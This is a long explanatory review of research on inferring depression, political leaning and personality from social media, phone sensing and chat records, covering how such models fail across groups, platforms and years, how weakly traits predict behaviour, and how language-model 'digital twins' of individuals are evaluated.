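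*Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) pretrained a model on tens of millions of weeks of behavioural data from wearables. Adding it to an existing model of pulse signals improved predictions on most health tasks, so the two kinds of data carry partly different information. Pretraining on so many people should reduce the dependence on one campus or one year, but learning how sensor patterns relate to depression still requires labelled examples, which come from much smaller studies.

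*How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of research on undergraduates, rated the evidence in every study as very low quality, partly because few of the studies had clinicians make the diagnosis. For location data, it lists the AUC of 0.82 that Müller and colleagues obtained for students. Because the review covers only undergraduates, that entry leaves out the AUC of just 0.57 that the same method reached in the national sample.

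It is also uncertain how much sensors add to simply asking people how they feel. Terhorst, Messner and colleagues (2025) described this as an open question for depression in *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction*. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026) noted that earlier studies usually combined all available data without checking what each source contributed, so they compared different combinations of data with a personalised baseline. In the same kind of comparison, behaviour had added almost nothing for the students in Colorado.

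## Models moved to other platforms, groups and years

Depression detectors trained on several years' phone data did little better than guessing when tested on a year left out of training. Models of posts and Likes can fail in the same way on other users, another platform, a later year or another population. This is rarely visible in published accuracy figures. According to *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024), most studies of depression test a model on data similar to its training data, and patient privacy makes large labelled collections hard to gather and share.

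### Politicians and ordinary Twitter users

By 2012, several papers had reported telling Republicans from Democrats on Twitter with more than 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, tested whether models like these would do as well on ordinary users. They collected up to 1,000 recent tweets per user from three groups of Americans, then trained and cross-validated the same kind of model within each group.

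| Users | Source of the political label | Number | Accuracy | Always naming the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Official websites | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Declared partisans | The user's Twitter profile | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Modest users | Readers' judgment of up to ten tweets | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The "modest" users mentioned politics but declared no side. The model's accuracy for them is barely 65% in the study's abstract and 68% in its results. With either figure, most of the model's advantage over the simple rule in the last column disappears. The model beats that rule by 40 percentage points for politicians but by only 8 for modest users.

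Earlier researchers had unintentionally tested their models on easy cases. They needed users whose politics they knew, so they looked for politicians and for people who announced a party. But people who announce a party also tweet about politics more, and in more partisan words, which makes them easier to classify. The hashtag #obama was the most common among the politicians, but it ranked 147th among declared partisans and 568th among modest users.

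Suppose that one in five users is outspoken and a model classifies 95% of them correctly, but only 60% of the rest. Testing the model on people with a party in their profile would give an accuracy of 95%, but its accuracy across all users would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67%.

To avoid repeating the mistake, Cohen and Ruths searched for political tweets for the readers to judge using only hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally. Partisan hashtags would have selected users whose tweets already revealed their political leaning. Even so, the modest users in their study are easier to classify than the average user. Of the 10,000 random users they started with, only about 3% received a label that at least three of five readers agreed on. Most of the others probably never wrote about politics, and nobody knows how well a model would classify them.

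The researchers also trained a model on each group and tested it on the other two.

| Trained on | Tested on politicians | Tested on declared partisans | Tested on modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Declared partisans | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Modest users | 54% | 57% | 68% |

Cohen and Ruths conclude that the models do not transfer at all. In their text, they give an accuracy of 11% for the politicians' model on modest users, but the figure in their own results is 66%. The 11% is hard to believe because, with two parties, reversing the model's answers would make them 89% accurate.

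The results in the table instead support the conclusion that modest users are hard to classify whatever the training data, because they reveal little. A model trained on politicians classified them almost as well as one trained on modest users, and a model trained on declared partisans did slightly better. However, the model trained on modest users was at a disadvantage because it had only 262 of them to learn from. Transfer failed most clearly between the two outspoken groups. The accuracy of the model trained on declared partisans fell from 84% on its own group to 62% on politicians, even though politicians are the easiest group to classify when a model is trained on them. Politicians and their supporters evidently use different words to express their politics.

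The same selection affects the AUC of 0.85 for party in the 2013 study of Likes, because its labels came from users who had filled in the political field of their profiles. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Beyond Binary Labels* that predictions from posts had succeeded only with publicly declared liberals and conservatives. They placed users on a seven-point scale instead of sorting them into two groups.

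### The same people on Facebook and Twitter

A model may do worse on a new platform because the users are different or because the same people write differently there. Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar (2018), in *Facebook versus Twitter*, separated these causes by comparing posts that the same people had written on both sites. These people disclosed more about their family, personal concerns and emotions on Facebook, and more about their needs, drives and ambitions on Twitter.

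Models trained on the Facebook posts predicted age, gender, stress and empathy more accurately than models trained on the tweets, partly because people had written more on Facebook. When Jaidka and colleagues trained the models on equal amounts of text, the Facebook and Twitter models were equally accurate.

A model trained on one platform may not work well on the other, even if separate models for each are equally accurate. The two platforms seem to provide about as much information per word, but partly through different subjects. A Facebook model that detects stress from remarks about family has fewer cues to use in a feed about career plans, even if the same stressed person wrote both. Someone with labels for both platforms can train a model for each, but someone with labels only for Facebook has to rely on enough of the cues appearing on both.

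### Later years

Age is the clearest example of a trait whose cues go out of date. Suppose a model is trained in 2010, when people who post about a certain boy band are about 15. By 2020, the fans who still post about it are about 25, but the model still estimates their age as 15. The new 15-year-olds post about singers who were not in the training data, so the model can't use those posts to estimate their age. Cues for gender can weaken too, for example if a game that mostly boys used to play becomes popular with girls.

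Training on newer text solves part of this problem. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, kept training language models on recent tweets and found that this helped the models handle later tweets. Such training needs only the text, not labels. It can teach a model that a new singer exists and which words people use about her, but to learn how old her fans are, the model still needs their ages or text that reveals them.

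### Signs of depression in Facebook posts

For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues asked patients at an American emergency department for access to their Facebook posts and medical records. They compared 114 patients diagnosed with depression with about five times as many who had no such diagnosis. The model received only posts that each patient with depression wrote before the first recorded diagnosis, and posts that the matched patients wrote in the same period.

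The model reached an AUC of 0.69. If the scores of patients with and without the diagnosis follow bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of those without it finds about 28% of those with it, and about 36% of the people flagged have the diagnosis. Posts from the six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, and posts from three to nine months before gave 0.62. The signal was stronger closer to the diagnosis, as one would expect if it reflected a developing illness.

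Patients who were later diagnosed with depression wrote more about tears, loneliness and pain, and used "I", "me" and "my" more often. They also wrote more about hospitals and surgery. Eichstaedt and colleagues note that depressed people visit emergency departments more often. But people who see doctors more often also have more chances to receive a diagnosis, so some of the model's accuracy may come from detecting frequent medical care rather than depression.

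Words such as "I" seemed a safe cue for depression because so many studies had found the link. The link is weak, however, with a correlation of 0.13 in a meta-analysis cited by Eichstaedt and colleagues. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* cites a meta-analysis suggesting that the link is equally present across ages, genders and kinds of text. The examples it gives do not include race.

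### The same words in Black and White Americans' posts

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, compared 868 Americans who had filled in a depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. Half were Black and half were White, matched by age and gender. White participants with more severe symptoms used "I" more. Black participants used "I" more than White participants overall, but their use did not vary with symptoms. Five topics, including self-criticism and worthlessness, were also associated with depression only in White participants' posts.

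The researchers then trained one model on each group, with similar amounts of text, and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlations with the questionnaire.

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 puts about 63 of 100 random pairs of people in the right order, and a correlation of 0.13 puts about 54 in the right order. With 434 people in each group, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The lower right cell matters most because it shows that training on Black participants' own posts did not help. A second kind of model, based on embeddings, gave the same pattern with lower figures.

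The questionnaire's reliability alone is very unlikely to explain why the correlation drops from 0.39 among White participants to 0.13 among Black participants. If the questionnaire measured depression less consistently among Black participants, the highest correlation a model could reach would be lower for them. But a correlation falls only with the square root of reliability, so the questionnaire would have to be about a tenth as reliable for Black participants as for White ones to produce the whole drop.

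Sunny Rai, the lead author, suggested two explanations to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. Models may need more data to learn the patterns in Black people's language, or Black people may not show signs of depression on social media. The paper adds that the signs may be in features it did not examine, such as tone of voice. Studies with more participants and with recorded speech could distinguish these explanations. The result also needs to be repeated in another sample. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* describes the evidence for a racial difference as emerging.

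### What retraining can repair

These failures have different causes, and new training data do not help equally with all of them.

A cue can change meaning between groups. If one group mostly uses "sick" to mean ill and another mostly uses it to mean excellent, a count of the word measures different things in the two groups. The same can happen with pronouns in different languages. Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is clear, and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between such pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean patients' speech. The patients all had bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the link.

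Depressed writers on the Chinese microblogging site Weibo often leave out the subject of a sentence, and they can use the Chinese word for "I" to express closeness to the reader. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* gives both as possible reasons why the pronoun contributed little to its model. Retraining fixes this kind of failure well if the new text contains other informative words, because the model learns the new meanings.

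The mix of people can also change while every cue keeps its meaning. Take a model that flags 70% of depressed people and 20% of everyone else. In a clinic where half the patients are depressed, it correctly flags 35 of every 100 people and wrongly flags 10, so 78% of its flags are right. In a population where one in ten is depressed, it correctly flags 7 of every 100 and wrongly flags 18, so only 28% are right. A good estimate of the new base rate is enough to correct the probabilities without retraining. But if the new population contains more people who reveal little, as among modest Twitter users, neither retraining nor adjusting for the base rate will restore the accuracy.

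A third kind of failure occurs when the link between the cue and the trait changes. Black participants in the study by Rai and colleagues presumably meant themselves when they wrote "I", but using the word more often was not associated with depression. Suppose that 60% of depressed people and 30% of others in one group use the word frequently. If the figures in a second group are 30% and 60%, retraining the model on that group reverses the word's weight and recovers all the accuracy. If they are 50% and 50%, retraining only stops the model from using a worthless cue. Any accuracy must then come from other cues, and Rai's models found almost none.

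### Why nobody can simply re-run the Likes models

Repeating the 2013 and 2015 studies with today's users would show whether the results still hold, but this requires Likes and questionnaire answers from the same people. The myPersonality app supplied both, but its data end in 2012, and its makers stopped sharing them in 2018.

Other routes to user data have also narrowed. Marengo and colleagues collected Italian posts between March and June 2018 through Facebook's Graph API, the interface that outside software uses to request users' data. They say it was then "still open" for their kind of research. Researchers now mostly have to ask volunteers to download and donate their own records, as in the studies of ChatGPT histories.

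The old weights are of little use without new data. The 2013 model covered 55,814 items. If a user today has 170 Likes and only 30 are among those items, the model can use only those 30, and accuracy in the original study was lower with fewer Likes. Pages that still exist may also have different fans. For example, a page liked mostly by students in 2010 may now be liked mostly by people in their thirties.

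Much of the literature therefore describes Facebook as it was before 2013. Most of the Facebook studies in the 2020 meta-analysis used myPersonality data. The 2023 test of GPT-4 on status updates used it too, so the posts were at least a decade old. Earlier Twitter research had a similar problem. Cohen and Ruths tried to obtain the datasets behind previous papers and got only one, reduced to a list of words for each user. They released all three of the datasets they built themselves.

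The platforms do not face this restriction. Facebook can keep retraining a model of age or gender on current Likes, because many users state both in their profiles. For personality, it would still need questionnaire answers or a substitute for them. Outsiders can't tell how accurate such a model would be, so the published figures may overstate what someone can infer with an old model and understate what the company can infer with its own data.

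### Do general language models escape the problem?

A language model used zero-shot isn't fitted to a sample of labelled users, so it can't pick up that sample's peculiarities. It also uses context, so it can usually distinguish "sick" meaning ill from "sick" meaning excellent. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) lists better adaptation to rapidly changing language as an advantage of such models.

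A language model may still treat frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression in everyone if most of its training text about depression describes White English speakers. Published research would do little to correct this, since even a recent review of reviews, *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, calls more first-person language the most consistent finding on language in mood disorders. The model also lacks the base rate for a new group unless someone supplies it. Zero-shot use should therefore help most when a cue changes its meaning, and less when the mix of people or the link to the trait changes.

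Direct tests since 2025 have had mixed results. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) tested models on several public collections of social media text. Zero-shot models performed well across the collections at detecting whether someone was depressed, but struggled to judge how severe the depression was. Models trained on labelled data often did better on severity. The good yes-or-no results also need to be checked for easy cases. If a collection contrasts people who openly discuss their depression with people who never mention it, a model could score well without being able to detect depression in people who keep quiet about it.

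There is little evidence on how well models transfer between languages. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, notes that much language-model research relies on English data and that performance can vary substantially across languages and cultures. The meta-analysis *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* reports a pooled accuracy of 77% for studies in English and higher figures for Chinese and other languages. These figures come from different studies with different data, so they do not show how well a model trained on English would work on Chinese.

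For personality, *Cross-Lingual Attention Distillation with Personality-Informed Generative Augmentation for Multilingual Personality Recognition* (2026) covers five languages, including Japanese and Chinese, by machine-translating English collections. A translated essay by an American student still describes an American student's life, so such a test can show that a model can process Japanese grammar, but not that it can detect how Japanese people express their personality.

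Tests across groups have also found differences in performance. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* tested how models classify the severity of depression in English, Spanish and Dutch. Balancing the data by age and gender changed the models' performance, and balancing by age had a notable effect. Reported accuracy therefore depends partly on who was in the sample, even for a general language model. In the zero-shot analysis of ChatGPT histories from four countries, the model failed to identify any of the older users.

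*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) reports how accurately five language models screened White and non-White people for psychiatric disorders. GPT-4.1 Mini did consistently well on anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress in both groups. The significance tests compare the models with one another within each group, so they help with choosing a model but do not show whether that model is equally accurate for both groups.

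Tests over time are even rarer. The comparison of scores from the Italian Facebook posts covered only two consecutive years. A better test would run the same model on posts from 2010, 2018 and 2026 and compare its scores with questionnaire answers from each year. The loss of platform data makes such a test hard to assemble.

Even large new datasets can include too few people from a particular group to show how well a model works for that group. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) has 187,093 conversations from 766 people, of whom 195 scored above the cut-off for depression. Seventy-one participants were Black, and 12 of them scored above it. If a model detected 6 of the 12, its true detection rate for Black users could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

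## From personality scores to what people do

Most people who want a personality prediction care less about the trait than about what the person will do, such as buy a product, quit a job or vote. Even an error-free score would help them only as far as traits predict behaviour. Psychologists have argued about how strong that link is since Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment* in 1968.

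### The 0.30 limit

Mischel reviewed studies that compared the same people's behaviour in different situations. The correlations were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, according to Fleeson (2004) in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, so the most talkative people at a party are often not the most talkative in a seminar. Trait scores predicted behaviour no better. In the W. W. Norton textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, the psychologist David Funder gives the limit claimed by Mischel and his supporters as 0.30, or 0.40 at most. These supporters, known as situationists, concluded that circumstances matter more than personality and that personality testing is a waste of time.

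Funder replies that a correlation of 0.40 isn't small. By the conversion used in the Hogan Assessments post, a trait score with that correlation predicts correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow a bell curve, the figure is 63%. Funder's example is an employer choosing people for an expensive training programme. Either level of accuracy could save that employer money.

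He also argues that the effects of situations on behavior look no stronger on the same scale. He and Daniel Ozer converted the results of classic experiments into correlations. Being in a hurry made people less likely to help someone in distress (−0.39), and isolating the victim made subjects more obedient in Stanley Milgram's experiments (0.42). A later review of social psychology put the typical effect of a situation at only 0.21.

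Each of these figures covers one feature of a situation that the experimenters varied. A real situation combines many, such as who is watching, what they ask for and how tired the person is, and together these could easily affect behavior more than a trait does. Funder's comparison is a good answer to the claim that traits are unusually weak, but it doesn't make a single act any easier to predict.

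### Averaging over many occasions

Seymour Epstein (1979) gave the more important reply. What a person does at one moment depends on passing circumstances, but their effects tend to cancel out over many moments. A person's average behaviour should therefore be much more predictable than any single act.

Fleeson tested this by having people carry handheld devices for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, on a scale from 1 to 7 for each of five traits. The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from one another, and it varied as much as their emotions did. But people's averages for one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages for another, which is among the highest correlations in psychology.

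People's behaviour can correlate weakly between any two moments but strongly between weekly averages. The Spearman-Brown formula, used to calculate the reliability of a lengthened questionnaire, also gives the correlation between averages of many moments. The correlation between two single moments replaces the original questionnaire's reliability in the formula. If that correlation is only 0.2, averaging five ratings a day for a week (35 ratings) gives a correlation of 0.90 between weeks.

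A trait score also predicts averages better than single moments. If it correlates with behaviour at one moment at r, its correlation with the average of k moments is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × a))

In studies of this kind, questionnaire scores for extraversion correlate at about 0.18 with how extraverted people act at a single moment and at about 0.42 with how extraverted they act on average. The table uses 0.2 for both r and a.

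| Moments averaged | Correlation between two such averages | Correlation of the average with the trait score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 35 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The last column levels off because averaging removes only the effect of passing circumstances. It can't make up for what the questionnaire fails to measure about a person's usual behaviour.

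People in these studies rated their own behaviour, and someone who sees himself as outgoing may rate his behaviour as outgoing whatever he is doing. This would make behaviour look more stable from week to week and closer to the questionnaire scores than it is. Outside observers might find lower figures for both, although Fleeson notes that other researchers found similar stability using various measures of behaviour.

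Fleeson concludes that both sides of the debate were right, because traits predict little about what someone will do at a given moment but a good deal about how they act over weeks.

### Do links with life outcomes hold up?

Careers, marriages and health depend on years of behaviour, so traits should predict them better than they predict single acts. Many older studies linked traits to these outcomes. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) retested 78 of these links with new participants, typically about 1,500 per link, after publicly registering his plans. He found a statistically significant link in the expected direction in 87% of cases. The links were typically 77% as strong as in the original studies, so an original correlation of 0.26 would shrink to 0.20.

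Soto's participants answered questions about their traits and their lives in the same online survey, so his data can't show which came first. The new correlations also tended to be larger where the original study had measured the outcome by self-report, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*. In a follow-up with 6,126 people, Soto (2021) found that most of the links hold across gender, age and ethnicity.

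In *Who Does Well in Life?* (2012), emotional stability correlated at −0.75 with negative emotions, a self-reported measure of well-being, but measuring both is close to asking people the same question twice. No personality trait correlated above 0.20 with income or wealth, while cognitive ability correlated at 0.34 with income and 0.40 with wealth.

A trait may also predict an outcome only because both depend on something else, such as age or education. Researchers have controlled for such factors inconsistently. The studies of personality and mortality that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in 2007 together controlled for more than 50 background variables, and few used the same combination.

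In *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, Beck and Jackson (2022) applied the same procedure to 171,395 people from ten long-running surveys, using their personality traits to predict 14 later events, including marriage, unemployment and death. They matched people who experienced an event with people who hadn't but whose background gave them a similar chance of it. If the two groups still differed in a trait, that trait helped predict the event beyond what the background variables could.

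Of the 70 possible links between five traits and 14 events, 26 (37%) held after matching, or 17 under a stricter statistical standard. The links were small. Each additional tenth of the extraversion scale raised the odds of moving in with a partner by about 6%. If someone has a 20% chance of doing so, a similar person who scores three tenths of the scale higher has a 23% chance.

The results for mortality depend heavily on the background variables. *Personality and Mortality Risk* (McGeehan, Sutin and colleagues, 2025) pooled long-term studies of 569,859 people, of whom 43,851 died. According to a University of Limerick summary, people high in neuroticism had a higher risk of death and conscientious people had a lower risk. After matching people on background variables, Beck and Jackson found no reliable link for either trait.

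They also ran the analysis with many combinations of controls. Neurotic people appeared to live longer in some analyses that controlled for self-rated health but not age, and to die earlier in some that controlled for age but not health. The link between neuroticism and lifespan almost disappeared when the analysis included most of the plausible controls.

These results can all be correct. If careless people exercise less and become ill, controlling for health removes part of the effect of conscientiousness. For the same reason, the usefulness of a trait score depends on what else is known about the person. Someone with no other information about an applicant would learn something from a neuroticism score, but an insurer who already knows the applicant's age and medical history would learn little more.

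### Single statements against five broad scores

A broad trait score adds up answers to many statements, and only a few of them may bear on a given outcome. Suppose that ten statements correlate at 0.3 with one another, and that an outcome depends only on the first, with a correlation of 0.20. The other nine then correlate with the outcome at 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.06, and the total score correlates with it at

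(0.20 + 9 × 0.06) / √(10 + 90 × 0.3) ≈ 0.12

Adding up the answers lost almost half of the correlation. Psychologists call the narrow characteristics behind single statements "nuances", and *Nuanced HEXACO* suggests there may be hundreds of them.

Stewart and colleagues (2022) compared the approaches on 53 outcomes that 6,126 people had reported about themselves. On average, the Big Five scores explained 16.6% of the variation, narrower subscales 18.0%, and single statements 20.9%. Single statements had a larger advantage on another set of ten outcomes, where models based on them explained a median of 9.7% of the variation among people left out of training, compared with 4.2% for the Big Five.

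In *Personality nuances and mortality risk*, Stephan, Sutin and colleagues (2025) studied how single self-descriptive statements relate to length of life in four samples with more than 22,000 people. Those who described themselves as active had a 21% lower risk of dying during the study period, the strongest link of any statement. René Mõttus, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2025) that mortality prediction "basically doubles" when single characteristics replace the Big Five. The gain comes from combining many statements, because a single one added little to the prediction from its broad trait.

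The better prediction from "active" may also have little to do with temperament, since some people may describe themselves as inactive because they are already ill. Stephan and colleagues found that clinical, behavioural and psychological factors partly accounted for the links.

These findings suggest a weakness in the usual method of predicting traits from footprints. A model that reduces thousands of Likes or words to five scores discards the kind of detail that made single statements more useful.

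### The chain from footprint to act

Suppose that a model's guesses correlate at 0.5 with people's trait scores, which is better than most studies of Likes or posts have achieved. The trait in turn correlates at 0.2 with some act. If the errors in the guesses have nothing to do with the act, the correlation between guess and act is again the product of the two:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Squaring this correlation gives the share of the variation explained, which is 1%. The guesses would put about 53 of 100 random pairs of people in the right order, compared with 56 for someone who knew the trait scores exactly and 50 by chance.

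Better guesses of the trait can't improve the prediction much, because the trait is so weakly related to the act. Even raising the first correlation from 0.5 to a perfect 1 only doubles the result, to 0.20. Predicting a person's average behaviour instead of a single act helps just as much. The trait's correlation with a week's average is 0.42, so guesses that correlate 0.5 with the trait would correlate 0.21 with that average.

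### Predicting acts from earlier acts

The calculation applies only to predictions based on an estimate of the trait. A model can also learn directly which records precede an act, without estimating anyone's personality. The 2015 study of Facebook Likes hinted at this, because scores built from Likes predicted substance use better than the volunteers' own questionnaires did.

Stankov (2023), in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, discusses research in which the Big Five traits together correlated at only 0.20 to 0.23 with income and educational attainment. Matz and colleagues predicted Americans' incomes from Facebook profiles with a correlation of up to 0.43. If traits were as weakly related to income in their sample, even perfect knowledge of the Big Five would not have produced a correlation that high. Facts such as age and gender accounted for only part of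 the Facebook result.

The simplest direct predictor is a person's own past behaviour. The earlier assumptions of 35 moments in a week and correlations of 0.2 also allow a comparison between this predictor and trait scores.

| What the model knows | Correlation with one later moment | Correlation with a later week's average |
|---|---|---|
| Trait guessed from footprints (0.5) | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Questionnaire score for the trait | 0.20 | 0.42 |
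| Behaviour at one past moment | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Average behaviour over a past week | 0.42 | 0.90 |

On these assumptions, a questionnaire score predicts a person's behaviour at a given moment about as well as a single observation at another random moment does. A week of records predicts the next moment about four times as well as the guessed trait does. The exact figures depend on Fleeson's self-ratings, and records of real behaviour may be less consistent. But the daily mood ratings of the 24 students with iPhones followed a similar pattern, since each student's usual mood was enough to predict them fairly well.

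Records can also capture the situation, which a trait score leaves out by definition. Suppose Lena talks for 70% of the time at parties and 10% of the time in seminars. If she spends equal time in both, her average of 40% is 30 percentage points off in each setting. Location and time logs from her phone can be used to distinguish the two, and a model can learn a separate habit for each. This fits interactionism, a middle position in the old debate, which holds that people differ mainly in how they react to particular situations.

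Past behaviour predicts less well when circumstances change. Someone's past commutes predict tomorrow's journey very well until they lose their job, and the students recorded during the pandemic took about half as many steps as earlier groups. Many important acts are also things the person has never done before. Most people about to divorce have never divorced, so predictions have to be based on what similar people did. A trait could help here because it applies across situations, including new ones.

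Researchers can also summarise behaviour without starting from a questionnaire. *Latent human traits in the language of social media* derived a set of traits directly from the words and phrases of tens of thousands of users. These traits avoid the biases of self-description, but they describe how people write online. To be useful, they would still need to predict something else.

The weakness of traits as predictors of behaviour therefore limits what someone can do with personality profiles alone, such as a purchased list of names with five trait scores each, but not what footprints reveal about behaviour.

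### When a correlation of 0.10 is enough

Explaining one per cent of the variation can still be useful if a decision covers enough people. Suppose a company can afford to contact 100,000 of the million people it could reach, and 2% of the million would buy its product. If it chooses whom to contact at random, it will find about 2,000 buyers.

Now suppose the company has scores that correlate at 0.10 with people's inclination to buy, and that both follow bell curves. About 2,960 of the 100,000 people with the highest scores would buy. The company would get nearly 50% more buyers than it would without the scores, at the same cost per contact, even though about 97% of the people it chose still wouldn't buy.

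For any one of those people, the score raises the chance of a purchase from 2% to about 3%, so the best prediction is still that the person won't buy. For a decision that splits the population evenly, guesses based on such scores would be right about 53% of the time, which is too low to justify refusing someone a loan or planning a conversation with them.

A case in between is a system that makes many small decisions about the same person, such as which post to show next. A slight advantage per decision adds up across a million customers because the scores are too high for some and too low for others, so the errors cancel out. But a system that mistakes a shy woman for an extravert repeats that error in every decision about her. Repetition helps only if the system also records how she responds and updates its guess, and by then it relies more on her past behaviour than on her personality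 score.

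## Language models that simulate particular people

Someone who holds a person's records can give them to a language model and ask it to answer new questions as that person would, without first reducing the records to trait scores. This simulation, often called a digital twin, could in principle keep the detail that five broad scores lose. The earliest such simulations were meant to represent populations rather than individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces them back to Argyle and colleagues, who coined the term "silicon samples" for simulated respondents. Together, the simulated respondents matched the spread of answers in a population, but Argyle and colleagues didn't check whether any of them answered like a particular real person.

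### A two-hour interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known simulations of real individuals. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours. It used a script from an existing research project, covering topics from people's life stories to their views on current issues, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

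Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used survey of American attitudes, and a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire. They also took part in five published experiments and played five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

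To simulate a participant, the researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They have revised the study several times since 2024, and the latest version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This version also tests other inputs, such as demographic facts alone or the participant's answers to other survey questions.

### What the 85% measures

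The study became known for one figure. A Stanford project page, which lists it as a working paper titled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, reports that the simulations reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own. This is a normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the simulation gets right / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

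Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, because no model can be expected to match an answer that the person changes within two weeks. But the resulting 85% is easily mistaken for the share of answers the simulations matched. In the latest version, the interview simulations matched 69.4% of the answers and participants repeated 79.5% of their own, so the normalized accuracy is 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, an intermediate version, reported a normalized accuracy of 83%.

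The table shows how much of this accuracy a model can reach with less information. The last column measures how much of the gap each method closes between always guessing the most common answer (59.3% accuracy) and people's own consistency (79.5%).

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalized | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
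| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

Giving everyone the most common answer to each question yields a normalized accuracy of 75%. Using demographic facts adds only about one point. Most of the widely cited 85% therefore reflects how similar people's answers are.

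The last column makes the simulations look less accurate but gives better evidence that they use personal information. An interview closes half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency, while demographic facts close almost none of it. The fine-tuned model, an open model called Qwen3.5-27B, was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 62.2% with only demographic facts, so its accuracy also depended mainly on the personal data.

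A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a woman answers yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always answers yes for her is right 80% of the time, and dividing 80% by 68% gives a normalized accuracy of 118%. A score near 100% therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned everything about someone.

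Two-hour interviews and a long survey helped the model predict what people would say about politics, religion and themselves, but not how they would divide real money in the games. Simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices in the games by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations based on demographic facts. People's own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so there was some room for improvement.

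### Two thousand people and 500 questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues, whose own tests of simulated individuals came later, point out that the interview data aren't public, which makes the study hard for outsiders to check. The closest thing to an independent replication is *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which used a different sample and no interviews. It surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves over January and February 2025. Participants spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning skills, economic preferences and purchases.

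The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini most of a person's answers and had it predict the rest. The held-back questions came from a pricing study and 16 classic experiments on errors of judgment. The model's predictions were 71.7% accurate. When people answered the same questions again two or more weeks later, their accuracy in reproducing their own answers was 81.7%. The researchers report the ratio of these two figures as 88%, which seems to confirm Park's result.

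The two ratios aren't comparable, however, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers / length of the scale)

A simulation that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Random guessing scored 59.2% on these questions, a normalized accuracy of 72%. On the GSS questions, it reached only 44%. The simulations based on 500 questions closed about 56% of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency.

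### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same simulated individuals a harder test. Of the original participants, 1,784 returned for at least one of 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. For each outcome, the researchers compared the person's answer with the simulated one, which was mostly generated by GPT-4.1.

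| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

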